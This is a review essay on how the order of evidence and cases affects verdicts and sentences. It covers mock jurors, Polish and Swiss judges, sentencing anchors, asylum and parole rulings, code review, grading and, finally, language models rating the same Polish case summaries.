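The strength of the evidence may help explain order effects. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, Schweitzer and Nuñez (2021) gave mock jurors a homicide trial with two strong and two weak items of evidence. In some studies the fingerprints were strong and the DNA was weak, and in another they reversed this to separate an item's strength from its type. Jurors convicted more often when the last item was strong than when it was weak. A further study with a different trial and six items again found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

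Those results are hard to reconcile with Pennington's, since a strong ending helped the prosecution in one set of experiments and a strong beginning helped it in the other. They are also hard to explain with the belief-adjustment formula, which predicts no order effect when every item points the same way. The formula fits them only if jurors treat a weak item as evidence against guilt. That could happen if a juror who has just watched a video confession expects more proof of the same quality and then gets a doubtful eyewitness.

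The order effect also depends on which judgement researchers measure. Charman and colleagues (2016) presented DNA evidence and an alibi in different orders. Maegherman and colleagues report that the first item influenced how participants evaluated the next one, while the last item had more influence on their overall judgement of guilt. One experiment can thus show primacy in the ratings of single items and recency in the verdict. A paper that reports only the ratings will seem to contradict one that reports only the verdict.

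The timing of the judgement has received the most attention. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked some participants for a probability of guilt after each witness and others only at the end. Participants who rated after each witness showed a recency effect, while those who rated at the end showed one only if they had received background information. Maegherman and colleagues report that end-raters without this information showed primacy instead, whereas Engel and colleagues mention only that they showed no recency.

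Qiao and Lagnado tested order effects with a case loosely based on the English prosecution of Sally Clark, who was tried over the deaths of her two sons. The prosecution and the defence each had four items of evidence. Among the 159 participants in the first study, those who gave a judgement after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts showed the same pattern. Those who gave a judgement only after each complete set of four showed no reliable order effect. In a second study, 93 participants judged the first set item by item and the last set as a whole, and they showed no reliable order effect either. The researchers infer that recency effects depend on people judging the latest evidence one piece at a time.

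Their data support a role for timing, but they do not show that judging the evidence as a whole removes recency. In the second study, the final estimates still differed by 5 points in the direction of recency. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error from about −4 to 15 points, so the effect could have been as large as the one in the theft case. The theft case is also a counterexample, because participants who judged only once, at the end, showed the full recency effect.

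After each item, participants in Qiao and Lagnado's item-by-item group also stated how likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. The researchers used these answers and the previous rating to calculate what the next rating should be under Bayes' rule, and the actual ratings came close. Yet the final ratings for the two orders were 19 points apart. Either the order changed how strong people thought the evidence was, or small errors accumulated over the eight steps. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because each calculation starts from the participant's own last rating.

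If recency comes from memory, letting participants reread the evidence should weaken it. The theft experiments did not allow rereading, which may have enlarged the effect. Neither Engel and colleagues nor Qiao and Lagnado varied whether participants could look back, although it would be easy to let half of them keep the file. Maegherman and colleagues cite indirect evidence from work on delay. Longer gaps between pieces of information increased recency and a longer wait before the final answer reduced it, as a memory account would predict.

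The medium in which evidence is presented explains less about order effects than researchers once hoped. In *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*, Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008) note that Walker and his colleagues had actors speak the arguments, and that Insko associated seeing a witness with recency and reading with primacy. But Kuhn and colleagues also cite studies from 1938 and 2005 that found recency with written material, and the theft and taxi cases are later examples.

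Order may also affect different people differently. Kassin and colleagues (1990) showed participants an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation placed before or after it. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more when the explanation came first, and the others when it came afterwards. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in experiments that report only group averages, making it look as if order had no effect.

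No single factor explains all the experiments' results. The most consistent result is that a side tends to gain when its whole case is moved from first to last and people judge the defendant soon afterwards. Primacy is more common when the early material is an opening statement or a side's own best witness. Stone's experiment remains an exception.

### How far short cases can stand in for trials

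Participants in Qiao and Lagnado's studies took about nine minutes, and those in the theft experiments about 45. In a trial lasting days, lawyers and witnesses repeat the important facts in openings, testimony, cross-examination and closings, so jurors may have already heard the "last" evidence several times. Engel and colleagues accept that this richer setting might neutralise order effects. It might also add to them, because advocates work hard to shape how jurors interpret the evidence, whereas Engel and colleagues' participants read it with only a line or two of argument.

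Researchers also tend to choose cases that could go either way, because order is unlikely to change the verdict in a case that everyone decides the same way. The 25-point gap in the theft case therefore doesn't show how many real verdicts depend on order. When the prosecution's case is very strong or very weak, the same shift in a juror's estimate would seldom change the verdict.

Most of these participants decided alone, unlike jurors, who decide as a group. An experiment by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018), which Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises, did include group deliberation. Mock juries heard a civil case, and some could discuss it after the plaintiff's evidence and before the defendant's, as several American states now allow. Juries that had talked halfway through gave more weight to what came after the discussion,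 contrary to the usual worry that early discussion commits jurors to the side they have just heard. The rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could discuss the case early and those that could not.

Kerr and Jung varied both when the strong evidence appeared and which side it favoured, so they could distinguish recency from a preference for one party. An early discussion helped whichever side benefited from closer attention to the later evidence. They attribute this to jurors treating the earlier evidence as already covered and spending their final deliberation on the rest. In the theft case, privately recording a leaning at the same point had made no difference. This fits their explanation, because ticking a box does not make jurors feel that the group has dealt with the evidence.

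Kerr and Jung see practically no evidence that more realistic conditions, such as a live trial or more representative jurors, materially change the results of mock-jury studies. Pennington's results reversed the earlier findings, which suggests more caution about the structure of the trial. Kerr and Jung's own experiment shows that deliberation does not reliably erase an order effect, but it leaves open whether deliberation reduces the recency effect that individual jurors show beforehand. To find out, a researcher would have to collect private verdicts before the jurors deliberate, in both orders of evidence, and compare them with the juries' verdicts.

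## Experiments with judges and other legal professionals

Few of the people in the mock-juror experiments had ever decided a real case. Judges' training and experience might protect them from order effects, but researchers have seldom tested this, partly because judges are busy and often can't accept payment. The few experiments on how judges weigh evidence have found recency effects, though not in every case or for every witness. More experiments have tested anchoring, most often using the sentence a prosecutor asks for as the anchor.

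### Six cases from Polish courts

Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. The judges had an average of 14 years' experience. Everyone read summaries of the same six real cases, which Bessis and colleagues later gave to a language model. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants read three cases in each order, and for three of the six they also rated guilt after the first half. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely innocent) to 1 (definitely guilty).

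Final ratings were higher when the incriminating half came last. The gap between the two orders was 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for lay people. A recency effect this clear would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

An interim rating widened the gap between the two orders, and an increase that large would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 when participants rated a case twice and a little under 0.1 when they rated it once. The recency effect therefore occurred even without an interim rating, but the rating roughly doubled it.

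Wojciechowski and colleagues correctly report no evidence that any group was less biased than the others, but this does not show that the groups were equally biased. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the professionals' average gap of 0.12 was a little over half that of the lay people. The 18 prosecutors supplied only about 54 ratings in each order. The data fit legal experience reducing recency without removing it at least as well as they fit experience making no difference. The groups also differed in other ways, since the lay people were acquaintances of the first author and were on average ten years younger than the judges.

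Participants took the booklets home in sealed envelopes and returned them about two weeks later, so nobody could check whether they had read the halves in the intended order. Wojciechowski and colleagues reply that if most people had ignored the instructions, no order effect could have appeared. This is a good defence of the overall result, since careless reading would shrink an order effect rather than create one, but a weaker defence of the comparison between groups. If attorneys skimmed both halves before rating anything, for example, they would look less biased than judges who followed the instructions.

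The researchers repeated the experiment with 52 psychology students, who read the booklets in a classroom with an experimenter present. Both the recency effect and the effect of the interim rating reappeared.

### Cases that mattered and cases that did not

The order effect varied greatly between cases. The gap was largest, at 0.29, in the case of a man who had confessed to buying amphetamine after a police drug test came back positive. A laboratory then found that the powder contained no banned substances. The gap was zero in the case of a stolen phone, where the two halves hardly conflicted. One half suggested that two people had taken the phone together, and the other suggested only one thief. The belief-adjustment model predicts this pattern.

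Some of the cases also have a natural sequence, which makes the reversed version harder to interpret. The laboratory result overrides the police test in either order, but someone who reads about the laboratory before the confession may think the confession came later. In another case, with a gap of 0.11, a teenager names a man as his dealer in one half and withdraws the accusation in the other. Someone who reads the withdrawal first could mistake the accusation for the boy's final position. This kind of confusion can't explain all the gaps, because a case about a forged building licence and one about drink-driving are easier to reverse and still had gaps of 0.21 and 0.19.

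Wojciechowski and colleagues also looked for a link between the two effects, because the quantum-probability account traces both to the same kind of mental representation. Across the six cases, the order effect and the effect of the interim rating had a correlation of 0.84. They call this preliminary because it rests on six data points. Another problem is that the two measures overlap. If D is the gap between the orders when people rate twice and S is the gap when they rate once, the order effect is measured as D and the effect of the interim rating as (D − S)/2. Even if D and S varied independently and by the same amount from case to case, the two measures would have a correlation of about 0.71. When the researchers measured the order effect across both rating conditions, the correlation was lower and no longer statistically significant.

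### Why an interim judgement mattered here but not in the theft case

In the theft case that Engel and colleagues gave to lay people, stating a leaning halfway through did not widen the gap between the orders. This may conflict less with the Polish result than it seems to, because the second theft experiment had about 55 people in each group. Its estimate of how much a stated leaning changed the gap in conviction rates has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on verdicts. The Polish result is less likely to be due to chance, because the interim rating had an effect in two separate samples.

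If the difference is real, the length of the cases may explain it. The theft file was much longer and had many separate items, so participants probably updated their view as they went, even when not asked to. Each Polish summary took only three to eight minutes. A reader who expects to rate such a short case once can keep both halves in mind and weigh them together, whereas an interim rating requires a judgement on the first half alone. The students' results support this explanation, because their test statistics suggest that nearly all of their order effect came from the cases they had rated twice. But the professionals and lay people in the main study showed some recency even with a single rating, so not everyone weighed the halves together.

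The form of the question may matter too. In the theft case, the halfway question and the final ones took different forms, whereas the Polish participants used the same ten-point scale both times. Someone who has just written 8 and then reads strong evidence of innocence may feel that the second number should differ to show that the new evidence counted. Part of the effect would then come from how people use the scale rather than from what they believe. An experiment could test this by asking for a leaning in words halfway through and a number only at the end.

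Medical research provides a further hint that early judgements can produce recency. Bergus and colleagues found a recency effect in medical decisions, but Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) did not when they re-examined the task. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Heard's team suggested that the results differed partly because the earlier study had asked for an initial judgement, which may have given participants a starting point to adjust from. Heard's team had also changed how the information was laid out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial judgement.

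An interim rating may also have an effect only the first time someone reads a case. When the students saw the cases again three weeks later, the order effect remained, but the interim rating no longer made a difference. They had already judged each case once, so even those who gave a single rating the second time were no longer forming a first opinion.

### A filmed trial for every criminal judge in Switzerland

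Enescu and Kuhn (2012), in *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, asked judges for a verdict instead of a rating. They sent a 20-minute film of a fictional trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The defendant was a driver accused of negligently injuring a motorcyclist and failing in his duties after the accident. A forensic expert testified that paint from the car matched paint on the motorcycle. A friend of the defendant gave him an alibi, and a teacher who did not know him testified to seeing a car of a different colour. The researchers made six versions of the film, one for each possible order of the three witnesses.

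Only 208 judges (11%) replied. Kuhn and Enescu had expected between 30% and 40%, according to their earlier report on the same study (2007, in *Sentencing*). They suggest that a reform of Swiss criminal law due that January had kept the courts busy. About half of those who replied were lay judges, who sit on Swiss criminal courts without legal training. All but one of the 208 gave a verdict, and 17% of those verdicts were convictions.

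| Order of witnesses | Convictions |
|---|---|
| Expert, alibi, eyewitness | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Alibi, expert, eyewitness | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Alibi, eyewitness, expert | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Expert, eyewitness, alibi | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Eyewitness, expert, alibi | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Eyewitness, alibi, expert | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Judges convicted in 9% of cases when the eyewitness testified last, 25% when he testified second and 20% when he testified first. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. There was no recency effect for the other two witnesses. Judges were no more likely to convict when the expert came last than first, and the alibi seemed to help the defendant more when it came first, although that trend was not statistically significant.

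This is weak evidence for a general recency effect. The researchers tested each of the three witnesses separately, which made a chance finding more likely. The eyewitness's advantage comes entirely from one of the six orders, in which none of the 35 judges convicted. In the other order that ended with him, the conviction rate was the same as the overall rate.

The researchers sent every judge in a court the same version of the film so that judges would not discover that others existed. This adds to the uncertainty, because colleagues may share habits or talk about a case, and a few lenient courts could produce a low conviction rate for a single order. But the published analysis treats each judge's verdict as independent.

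Reviewers of the Swiss project also pointed out that judges always read the file before a real trial. Polish judges read a file prepared by the prosecutor, and Wojciechowski and colleagues think this probably biases their first impression towards guilt. In both countries, then, a judge at a real trial already knows something about the case before hearing the evidence that an experiment would present first.

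### Sentencing demands and dice

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran the best-known experiments on anchoring among German legal professionals. In one case they used, a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) explains that practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the number was random. Participants said whether it was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

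To make it clear that the number was random, the researchers then had junior lawyers throw dice, which were loaded so that they always gave three or nine. Participants wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand, and 79% later said it had been irrelevant to their decision. Those who had thrown the higher number still gave longer sentences. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), which reports these experiments, concludes that even blatantly random demands influence experienced legal professionals, although the lawyers who threw the dice were at the start of their careers.

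Other experiments used less artificial sources of anchors. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe one in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. Across this research, experienced judges were as susceptible as novices but felt more certain of their decisions.

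Englich attributes the effect to the facts that the comparison brings to mind. To decide whether nine months is too high, a judge first considers whether nine months could be right, and so recalls facts that would justify it. Those facts are then easier to recall when the judge chooses a sentence. In another experiment with dice, legal experts sorted words from the shoplifting case as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had thrown a high number sorted the incriminating words faster than those who had thrown a low one. If this explanation is right, an anchor works partly by changing which evidence the judge thinks about, much as an early interpretation of a case might.

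### How large the effect is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 results from 29 studies of sentences and damages. The studies had 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The paper reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. The effect was 0.58 for seeing an anchor instead of no anchor, and 0.91 for seeing a high anchor instead of a low one. The second figure is larger because the two anchors pull decisions in opposite directions.

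Bystranowski and colleagues expected smaller effects among professionals than among lay people, and larger effects from legally relevant numbers than from irrelevant ones. They found preliminary evidence that expertise and relevance influence the size of the effect. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results are less likely to be published, so the true average effects may be smaller.

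The experiments with judges and lawyers vary in the strength of their evidence. The meta-analysis lists 52 participants and an effect of 0.80 for the dice experiment, with a margin of error from about 0.2, a small effect, to 1.4, a very large one. Three earlier experiments by Englich and Mussweiler had 19, 44 and 16 participants. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, drew on a pool of over 600 trial judges in three countries. Anchors affected these judges' decisions too, and the meta-analysis lists effects from 0.14 to 0.95 in comparisons with judges who saw no anchor. The judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

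*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all areas of research, raises a more specific doubt about the dice. It puts the average effect of a high anchor over a low one at about 0.83, and the effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect is weaker or absent when the number is random or when people merely happen to see it before they make an estimate.

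The dice experiment falls between these categories. The number was random, but participants wrote it down as a prosecutor's demand, in the same unit as the sentence, and then had to judge whether it was too high or too low. That last step may matter a great deal. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that no real judge has to make such a comparison, and that anchoring can disappear when participants don't make it. They cite an experiment in which a courtroom spectator shouts out a sentence. Bystranowski and colleagues list two effects from that experiment, 0.92 and only 0.16.

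The dice result is therefore good evidence that lawyers can be influenced by a number they know is meaningless when a procedure makes them consider it as a possible sentence, but poor evidence that a stray number in a courtroom would have the same effect. The influence of a prosecutor's real demand is much better established, but it is harder to call a mistake because, as Imhoff and Nickolaus note, a judge may reasonably treat the figure as another legal expert's opinion. It is similarly unclear whether a judge who is influenced by an AI system's figure is making a mistake.

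### When both sides name a number

Most anchoring experiments present a single demand, but German judges hear one from each side, the prosecution's first. Englich argues that this order disadvantages the defendant. She reports unpublished experiments in which judges gave lower sentences when the defence made its demand first. In one of them, the size of the prosecutor's demand no longer mattered if the defence had already asked for one month. These results suggest a primacy effect, whereas researchers usually find recency effects with evidence.

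Imhoff and Nickolaus registered their predictions in advance and tested the claim with 475 German law students. The students read a detailed file about a man who had killed another with a glass bottle, read both closing speeches, and chose a prison sentence. The researchers varied the prison sentences demanded in the two speeches and the order of the demands.

| Prosecution's demand (months) | Defence's demand (months) | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
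|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months, and when the defence asked for 48 months less, it fell by 17 or 18. Across all three pairs of demands, reversing the order changed the average sentence by less than a month, and the published figures rule out a difference of more than about five months.

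When the prosecution's and defence's demands were far apart, the students' sentences varied far more, so the students did not all settle on the midpoint. This suggests that some followed the prosecution and others the defence. Widely separated demands may therefore make a sentence less predictable even if they leave the average unchanged.

The participants were students, not judges. They could turn back to the earlier demand, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend allowing this on the grounds that German judges take notes and have both figures in front of them when they decide. Their experiment deserves more weight than the unpublished results because it is large and published, and its predictions were fixed beforehand.

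Speaking first could still give the prosecution an advantage that this design can't detect, because the researchers chose both demands. In an earlier experiment that Englich describes, defence lawyers recommended longer sentences when they heard a prosecutor ask for 34 months than when they heard one ask for 12, although none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Other judges and prosecutors then saw the paired demands and chose a sentence. The prosecutor's demand influenced them mostly through its effect on the defence's demand. The experiment did not measure what the defence lawyers would have recommended before hearing any number, which researchers would also need to know to find out whether this effect harms defendants on average.

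## Records of real decisions made in sequence by people

The judges and lawyers in these experiments knew that their answers would not affect a real case. Court records show how experienced people decide when the consequences are real, and they can cover far more decisions than an experiment. Researchers use them to study the order of whole cases rather than the order of evidence within one case. Earlier verdicts may influence later ones, and the number of cases since the last break may also matter.

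A carry-over effect can make officials less likely to grant a request after granting the previous one, which leads them to alternate, or more likely to, which leads them to repeat themselves. One possible cause of alternation is contrast, where a middling claim looks weak after a strong one. Contrast depends on the previous case rather than its verdict. If a judge has to deny a very strong claim because the applicant missed a deadline, contrast would still make the next claim look weaker.

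### How a queue can imitate a carry-over effect

Researchers can randomize the order of cases in an experiment but not in court records, so the verdicts in those records can form a pattern even if none of them influenced another.

Suppose one judge grants 10% of claims and another grants 80%. Each hears 100 claims in random order, and neither is influenced by the previous decision. In their pooled records, about 72% of the claims that follow a grant succeed, compared with 23% of those that follow a denial. This gap comes only from the difference between the judges, though it could be mistaken for a strong tendency to repeat the previous decision.

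Comparing each verdict only with others by the same decision-maker removes this problem but creates a small bias in the opposite direction. If a jury convicts in 15 of 30 trials, then 14 of the other 29 verdicts are guilty (48%) for any one conviction, compared with 15 of 29 (52%) for any one acquittal. Verdicts in a random order would therefore seem to alternate slightly.

Similar cases can also arrive together. If a judge gets several strong claims in a row, the grants will cluster, which again looks as if the judge is repeating earlier decisions. Random ordering prevents this, so how far to trust each study depends largely on how its cases were ordered.

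### Asylum judges who alternated

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, analysed 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges took them in the order they arrived, so they could not choose which claim came next. The order was not perfectly random, because a war can bring many similar claims at once. Such surges would make grants cluster, but the researchers found that judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim.

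Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting the previous claim than after denying it. The average grant rate was 29%. The comparison controlled for how many of the judge's last five decisions were grants, how other judges in the same court had been deciding, and case characteristics such as the applicant's nationality and whether they had a lawyer.

The effect reached 3.3 points in narrower groups of cases. It was stronger among judges who granted close to half of the claims they heard, and when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, but weaker among more experienced judges. According to ABA Journal's *Gambler's fallacy affects immigration judges, study says*, judges with moderate grant rates were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials.

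Chen and colleagues estimate the share of decisions reversed because of the sequence as twice the effect times the grant rate times the denial rate. Their estimate is about 0.2% for the full sample, or some 300 of the 150,357 decisions, and 2% for the largest effect. The effect is small for the system as a whole, but an applicant denied asylum because of it faces deportation. The records do not show who deserved asylum, so they cannot be used to identify these applicants.

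The same paper includes two settings where the researchers could identify mistakes. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed real loan files in random order and knew their decisions would not affect any borrower. Among officers with moderate approval rates who earned a flat fee, alternation reversed up to 9% of decisions. Paying more for accuracy reduced the effect. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, even for pitches that crossed the plate in the same place. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the strike zone, where the call is hardest.

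Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens out over short runs. Before opening the next file, a judge who has just granted a claim expects a weaker one. A contrast effect can occur only once the judge has seen both cases. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared cases that followed the same verdict and tested whether the strength of the previous case still affected the decision. It had no effect for either the asylum judges or the loan officers, which favours the gambler's fallacy. The researchers do not rule out contrast, because they could measure the strength of the earlier case only roughly.

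A private quota on grants per week fits the data less well. A judge with such a quota would care how many claims had been granted, not whether the latest one had been, but the latest decision had an effect of its own.

The previous applicant may also affect a judge's decision. In *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, Chen and Nagarathinam used American asylum records from the same years and scored how much each applicant's skin tone differed from the previous applicant's. They report that judges were 0.25% more likely to deny asylum for each point of difference, up to 3.5% for the largest difference. This is a contrast effect in the strict sense because it depends on who the previous applicant was, not on how the judge ruled in that case.

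### Old Bailey juries that repeated themselves

Juries at London's main criminal court showed the reverse pattern, in which a guilty verdict in one trial made a guilty verdict in the next more likely (Microeconomic Insights, *Jury verdicts*). *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2019) studied more than 27,000 verdicts from the 18th and 19th centuries, returned by over 900 juries that each heard one case after another.

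Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that juries tended to repeat their verdicts. They compared verdicts within the same jury, so differences in harshness between juries cannot explain the result. Such comparisons are slightly biased towards alternation, which makes the finding stronger. With about 30 verdicts per jury, the bias would be only a few percentage points.

Clustering of similar cases is a more serious concern. If the court tended to try strong prosecutions one after another, convictions would come in runs even if earlier cases had no effect on jurors. Comparing verdicts within a jury does not rule this out. Clustering could have created or exaggerated the repetition at the Old Bailey, but it would have hidden alternation among the asylum judges. The direction of the asylum result is therefore more secure, although the effect is small.

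Both results could still be right. An experienced asylum judge has a settled idea of a typical claim and may expect a weak one after a strong one. New jurors have no such standard and may base how much proof they require on their first conviction. If so, the tendency to repeat verdicts should be strongest in a jury's first few trials and then fade. Jurors also decide as a group, so after persuading one another that a certain kind of witness is reliable, they may carry that conclusion into the next trial.

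### Israeli parole rulings

The best-known study of decisions made in sequence, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), is more about the judges' breaks than the previous verdict. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, most of them for parole. The judges had an average of more than 22 years' experience and spent about six minutes on each case. A morning snack and lunch divided their day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

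The fall to almost zero depends on the last cases in each session. When the researchers looked only at the first 80% of cases, the fall was about 45 points. Even a fall of that size would be hard to miss, but when they showed 16 parole board members three possible patterns, none chose the right one, and 15 thought that order made no difference.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take more work. They averaged 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. But the researchers did not measure tiredness, and every break included food, so they could not separate the effect of eating from that of rest.

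Critics soon questioned whether the order of cases was random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they learned prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they took legal representation into account. Glöckner points out that they did not say whether it was as steep as before.

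Glöckner's own objection concerns when judges stop for a break. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits but will not start one that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, the judge could finish 46% of the cases that would end in refusal, but only 12% of those that would end favourably. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases the judge could still finish would get a favourable ruling. The judge leaves the longer case until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. That share can therefore fall steeply before a break even when order has no effect on any ruling.

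The simulated sessions began with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the original study. The simulation also needs a judge who can roughly guess how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Without any foresight, the simulated fall shrank to about 15 points. This smaller fall resulted from correlation between successive rulings, combined with the exclusion of the last 5% of cases in each session, as in the original study. Those cases would more often have been long, favourable ones. Glöckner concludes that scheduling could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points.

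Others reject the finding because of its size. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect. Glöckner converts the fall to a standardised effect of 1.96, while a test of mental depletion in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04. This difference is a good reason to doubt that tiredness caused the whole fall, but tiredness may still have caused part of it.

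### The reply with new data

Two of the original researchers later studied newly collected files from the same parole system. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) again found that prisoners who appeared later in a session did worse, but the fall was about half as large as in the original study.

| | Danziger and colleagues | Meier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
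| Rulings | 1,112 over 50 days | 804 over 82 days |
| Favourable at the start of a session | About 65% | About 60% |
| Favourable towards the end | Almost zero | About 30% |
| Postponed decisions | Counted as refusals | Left out of the main analysis |
| What set the order | Mostly when the prisoner's lawyer arrived | Officials say the prison service set it at random |

The new data are a fairly good answer to the objection about lawyers. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 points more likely to have a lawyer than later ones, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about 3 points in the parole rate. The decline also appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

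The evidence against Glöckner's explanation is more mixed. If judges avoided long cases before a break, the last cases should be unusually short and account for much of the decline. Dropping the last case of every session barely changed the decline, and dropping the last three left a smaller but still sizeable one. Meier and colleagues also found no sign that cases became shorter during a session. That check is weaker, because its margin of error allows for a fall of more than two minutes over ten cases, which is about the difference in length between a favourable ruling and a refusal.

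The two papers also disagree on what determined the order of prisoners. In the newer data, only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times cannot have set the order for everyone. Meier and colleagues add that traffic delayed prison vans and some lawyers, which could have changed the order in ways unrelated to the merits of the cases. Apart from legal representation, the characteristics they measured were similar early and late in a session. They calculate that unmeasured differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the measured ones to fully explain the decline. This is reassuring only if the measured characteristics are a good guide to the unmeasured ones, such as what a prisoner says at the hearing.

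A moderate decline within sessions is therefore plausible, but the fall from 65% to zero is not a sound estimate of how tiredness affects judges. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on AI in law cite the "hungry judge" finding to play down worries about bias in automated decision aids.

The parole records also show some repetition in rulings. In the original data, judges who had ruled favourably more often earlier in the day were more likely to do so again, the opposite of what a daily quota would produce. Meier and colleagues likewise found that judges were more likely to grant parole after granting it to the previous prisoner. But if the board hears prisoners from one prison together, and some prisons send stronger candidates, the same pattern would appear without any carry-over from one decision to the next. As at the Old Bailey, an imperfectly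 random case order can produce repetition more easily than other patterns.

### Code reviewers and graders

Outside court, an item's position can affect how much attention it gets as well as the verdict on it. Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a project, and GitHub lists the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined the comments on 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of lines added.

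File names are not random, so the files at the top may have needed more discussion. To test the effect of position, the researchers asked 106 participants to look for two bugs in different files and swapped the files' positions between groups. The odds of finding one bug were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other. The pattern is common in the records of everyday work, and the experiment shows that position itself can cause reviewers to miss some kinds of bugs.

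Alphabetical order creates a similar problem in grading. Wang, Pei and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias and System-Induced Surname Initial Disparity*, studied a large American university where the grading software listed students by surname. Work graded later received lower marks and harsher comments, which left students at the end of the alphabet about 0.6 points out of 100 behind those at the beginning. A few teachers graded from Z to A, and in their classes the disadvantage moved to students at the beginning of the alphabet, a reversal that differences between the students could hardly explain.

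## Experiments with models that decide a case

A court hears each case once, so its records can't show how the case would have ended if the evidence had come in a different order. A language model can decide the same case hundreds of times, with the evidence in either order, without remembering earlier attempts. Experiments have found recency effects in several models, though some give more weight to what comes first and a few show no clear order effect. Models also respond to their own earlier decisions, to numbers and to the outcomes of past cases, but not always in the direction that anchoring predicts.

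### The Polish cases again

Bessis and colleagues used the six case summaries that Polish judges, lawyers and lay people had already rated. They ran 720 trials each with GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). For each trial, they randomly chose the case, the order and whether the model gave one rating or two. The table gives average final ratings, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

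| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, exonerating half last | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| One rating, incriminating half last | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Gap | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Two ratings, exonerating half last | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Two ratings, incriminating half last | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |
| Gap | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

Every gap is in the direction of recency, and an interim rating widened all three. GPT-5.2 was the least affected by order, and when it rated only once it may not have been affected at all. The six defendants differ greatly in how guilty they look, so a group of trials that drew more of the damning cases by chance would have a higher average. Judging by the published spreads, groups of this size would normally differ by about 0.25 by chance. Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case and found a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 overall, but they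 report no separate test for single ratings.

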